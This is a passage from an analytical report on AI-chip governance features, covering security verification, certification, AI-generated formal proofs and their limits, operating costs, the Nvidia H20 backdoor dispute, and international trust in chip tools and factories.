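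The governance feature also needs testers who don't work for the manufacturer. A bank that buys weak security loses money and changes supplier, but an owner who wants to evade a rule benefits if the governance feature is weak. The manufacturer may lose nothing either, so neither it nor the owner has much reason to look for faults.

AISS's outside testers, at the University of Maryland, had $4.96 million, or 6.6% of the programme's planned budget. The same share of the $50 million assumed earlier for designing a governance feature would be $3.3 million, which is probably too little for testers who have to match the capabilities of a state's laboratories. DARPA also left much of the checking out of AISS. Leef lists a separate project, ARCHS, for checking designs against security rules at the RTL, gate and layout stages. Projects on detecting Trojans and on vulnerability to optical probing were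 still concepts in 2021.

### Security verification

Ordinary verification shows that a chip does what it should. Security verification also has to show that the chip does nothing more, which Cron and Wang call "a much harder problem".

*Security Verification of SoC Hardware* (Borza 2024), a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, divided security verification into three parts. Engineers check that security features such as secure boot work. They trace secrets through the chip to make sure that a key can't reach an insecure block and that nobody can overwrite protected data through the test circuits. They also check what happens if someone probes or disturbs the silicon directly. That last part matters most for a governance feature, but the tools were not ready for it. Borza wanted formal tools that could better analyse "real physical realizations" instead of idealised models.

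Formal verification proves a property for every possible input, but only on designs small enough for the software to handle. Simulation and emulation work on a whole SoC, but they test only the cases engineers run. Testing every pair of inputs to a 64-bit adder, at a billion pairs a second, would take about 10²² years. According to *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023), most systems at the time received "little to no formal security verification".

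Verification tools also need information about which registers hold secrets and which blocks may read them. Borza complained that suppliers had no standard way to provide it. The industry body Accellera had a format for individual IP blocks, which the engineering association IEEE was turning into a standard called P3164, but Borza wanted it extended to handle whole SoCs better.

He also wanted more precise entries in the CWE, a public catalogue of weaknesses. In his slides, he ticked "Firmware Not Updateable" but not an entry on poor isolation in the network connecting a chip's blocks. Presumably a tool can check the first with a yes-or-no test, while the second requires judging how much isolation is enough.

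Borza expected AI tools to raise productivity but doubted that they would cover every threat. These tools are now available, but engineers still lack a single reliable measure even for logic locking, and few chips work correctly the first time they are made.

### Certification

A regulator can't repeat all this checking for every product, so it would probably rely on certificates. An accredited laboratory tests a product against a published standard, and a public body certifies the result. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels, with higher levels requiring stronger protection against tampering. Existing certificates may have limited use for governance features if the laboratory assumed the owner would keep the device in a guarded room.

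The certification laboratory's fee should matter little at high volume. A $5 million fee would add $1 per chip to a run of five million. Time is a bigger problem, because a certificate normally applies to one version of the hardware and firmware. When a patch is urgent, the regulator may have to choose between allowing uncertified firmware and leaving a known vulnerability unpatched. The laboratory can save time by reviewing only the changes, but someone first has to show that they don't affect anything else.

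### Proofs written by AI

AI is rapidly lowering the cost of formal software verification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) notes that experts took years to specify seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, and prove it correct. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

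Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned the expected outcome of each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker, verified them. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.

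Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the output at a billion lines of Rocq, or about four million lines per entry point. That is too much for anyone to read, but reading it is unnecessary because Rocq's kernel rejects any wrong proof step, whoever wrote it.

Such proofs would be useful for governance firmware. Licence files, location challenges and firmware updates all come from outside the chip, and attackers often break into devices with malformed files that corrupt memory. Anthropic's proofs are for RISC-V programs, which the small processors inside Nvidia's GPUs reportedly run. But Anthropic modelled single-threaded programs on Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Firmware often runs without an operating system and controls hardware directly, so engineers would have to model that hardware too. As a start, researchers have proved properties of a small teaching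 operating system's kernel on a model with eight processor cores, a disk and power cuts.

Other groups are applying the same methods elsewhere. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete compiled program on x86, the instruction set of most server CPUs. Because the proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. The project uses AI models guided by human experts.

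Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company Harmonic now uses its AI agent, Aristotle, to verify both software and chip designs. In a software library for arithmetic on very large numbers, Aristotle fixed bugs and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Public-key cryptography uses this kind of arithmetic, so a similar proof could help a designer replace a large accelerator with a smaller one. Researchers have also proved, down to the circuit, that a processor and the encryption program running on it leak no secrets through timing, though the proof doesn't cover leaks through power use.

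Suppose verification takes up half of the $50 million for a governance feature, roughly its share of project time in Siemens EDA's survey, and AI does 80% of that work for almost nothing. The company saves about $20 million. That is $1,000 a chip in a run of 20,000 but only $4 in a run of five million.

### What the proofs leave out

EconoTimes notes that Anthropic's proofs don't show that the libraries have no other bugs. A licence checker that accepted every licence, forged or genuine, could pass this kind of test as long as it never crashed. To rule that out, someone has to write a specification of what the checker should accept.

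AI is much less reliable at writing specifications than at proving them. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across servers. Claude essentially wrote a textbook version of the underlying algorithm that bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Specifications written by leading AI models scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program. In another study, 89.5% of an AI agent's mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original, so about a third of those that compiled meant something else.

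Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, which gives them a reason to stress the need for experts. But Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes similar errors. The testers found no shortcuts in Claude's proofs, but its definitions sometimes swapped the order of "for every" and "there exists". In a chip licensing scheme, that error could turn "for every chip there is a licence that unlocks it" into "there is a licence that unlocks every chip", which would be disastrous. Claude also assumed that attackers would have less information than real ones do. Succinct recommends that people write the definitions by hand and leave only the proofs to AI.

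Bugs can also be outside the part of a program that a proof covers. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) discusses a program with proofs in Lean, another proof checker. In 105 million runs, tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* identifies side channels and the gap between the specification and the real world as two weaknesses that remain after a proof. A chip's owner can exploit both with a laboratory. For example, a proof about firmware assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly, and only physical protection can keep that assumption true when someone is tampering with the chip.

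### Running costs

Keys, firmware and inspections cost money for as long as the chips are in use. Cron and Wang mention that companies have to coordinate keys from design to the field so that the right key unlocks the right chip. A governance scheme adds a private key for signing licences, and a thief who copied it could license every chip that accepts its signatures. The key's legitimate holder needs tamper-resistant storage, a backup at another site and a rule requiring several people to approve each use.

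If each chip stores the matching public key in memory that nobody can change, the holder can't replace a stolen key unless the designers put spare public keys on the chip from the start, along with a safe way to retire the first one.

Firmware maintenance may become more urgent. Anthropic warns that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so security flaws that might once have stayed hidden for years will be found sooner. The manufacturer has to keep fixing them even in designs it no longer sells.

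False alarms are unavoidable in a large system. Suppose location checks wrongly flag 0.2% of five million chips in a year and correctly flag 5,000 smuggled ones. Investigators then have about 15,000 cases, two-thirds of them false. Chips that stop responding add more work. Each may be broken, in storage or in another country, and someone has to confirm what happened to it before its replacement goes on the register.

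The table gives a rough annual bill for five million chips. The staffing and prices are assumptions, chosen to show the scale.

| Task | Assumed work | Cost per year | Per chip over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware maintenance | 20 engineers at $400,000 | $8 million | $8 |
| Key custody | 10 staff at $300,000, two sites at $1 million | $5 million | $5 |
| Inspection | 500 sites twice a year, three people for a week each time | $20 million | $20 |
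| False alarms | 10,000 cases at $500 | $5 million | $5 |
| Failed chips | 2% of chips a year at $50 | $5 million | $5 |
| **Total** | | **$43 million** | **$43** |

The inspection figure assumes that each inspector costs $300,000 a year, including travel. The total is more than four times the $10 a chip for design work in a run of this size, but far below the $300 that a 1% slowdown costs the buyer. Leaving out inspections would nearly halve the total. AI could write patches and sort false alarms, and cutting the cost of those two tasks by 80% would save about $10 a chip. Inspectors would still have to travel to the sites and examine the seals.

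### The H20 dispute

Suspicion can reduce a manufacturer's sales even if its chips are sound. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said unnamed US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

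The Chip Security Act had been before Congress for about two months, and American researchers had been publishing proposals for such features since at least January 2024. The proposals may therefore have lost Nvidia some trust before anyone required such a feature. China also wants to build up its own chip industry, so it is hard to tell how much of the complaint was about security.

Nvidia denied the accusation in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., which it published in English and Chinese. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies Reber as a former US government cybersecurity official. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia also urged US policymakers to abandon proposals for tracking or disabling chips through hardware.

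Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers or hostile states could exploit. GPUs run in hospital scanners and air-traffic systems, so a shutdown could be dangerous. Its author, Reber, rejects the comparison between a kill switch and a phone's remote-wipe function, because the phone's owner chooses whether to use remote wipe, and instead compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

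His historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws, and the government's access made users distrust it. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Clipper therefore also shows how hard it is to build a feature that users can't bypass.

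Supporters of governance features can answer some of Nvidia's objections. A location check or an attestation report doesn't let anyone disable a chip, and the draft Chip Security Act that CSIS described did not require kill switches. An open root of trust would let outsiders look for secret functions. Nvidia's customers already depend on a key they don't control, because secure boot accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

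Nvidia's objection is much stronger against expiring licences. A chip that needs a new licence to keep running will stop if the licensing office is hacked, closed or hostile. Longer licences reduce that danger but let smuggled chips run longer, up to six months with a six-month licence. Making the feature optional, as Nvidia did with its own location software, avoids the objection but does little against smuggling, since a smuggler can leave it turned off.

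### Trusting the tools and the factory

Publishing a design doesn't prove that the chip matches it. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the training of large AI models and to verify the limit with a feature on every AI chip. The United States would worry that China could defeat the feature, and China would worry that the feature could also spy on its users or shut the chips down. Both would have to trust the software that turned the RTL into a layout, the suppliers of the IP blocks and the factory that made the chips. Any of these could add a hidden function or weaken a protection.

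Tools like those planned for AISS could make this harder. Cron and Wang saw an advantage in keeping some security mechanisms inside the tools, which could insert them "without exposing the design intent" to the chip's designers. This secrecy makes sense against thieves, but a rival government would be wary of a circuit whose purpose the tool hides even from the engineers using it. Logic locking and obfuscation cause a similar problem because they make a design harder for both pirates and inspectors to understand.

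Control of the licence key is another difficulty. If every licence needs both states' signatures, either state can block the other's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, each state can secretly license its own chips.

Formal proofs could settle some of these doubts. Each state could check the same proof with a checker it wrote itself, so neither would have to trust the AI that produced the proof. Each could also turn the agreed RTL into gates with its own tools and check that the other's netlist does the same thing. These checks go no further than the layout, which the states would still have to compare with real chips.

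Examiners could choose finished chips at random and take them apart. If 1% of the chips contained a hidden change, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If one in ten thousand did, the same chance would require a sample of 30,000. At the B200's manufacturing cost of $6,400, the smaller sample would destroy about $1.9 million worth of chips and the larger one $192 million, not counting laboratory work. The examiners would also have to recognise the change among the B200's 208 billion transistors. A governance feature on a small separate die, made on an older process, would be cheaper to sample and easier to examine, but both states would still need to know that the main chip couldn't bypass it.
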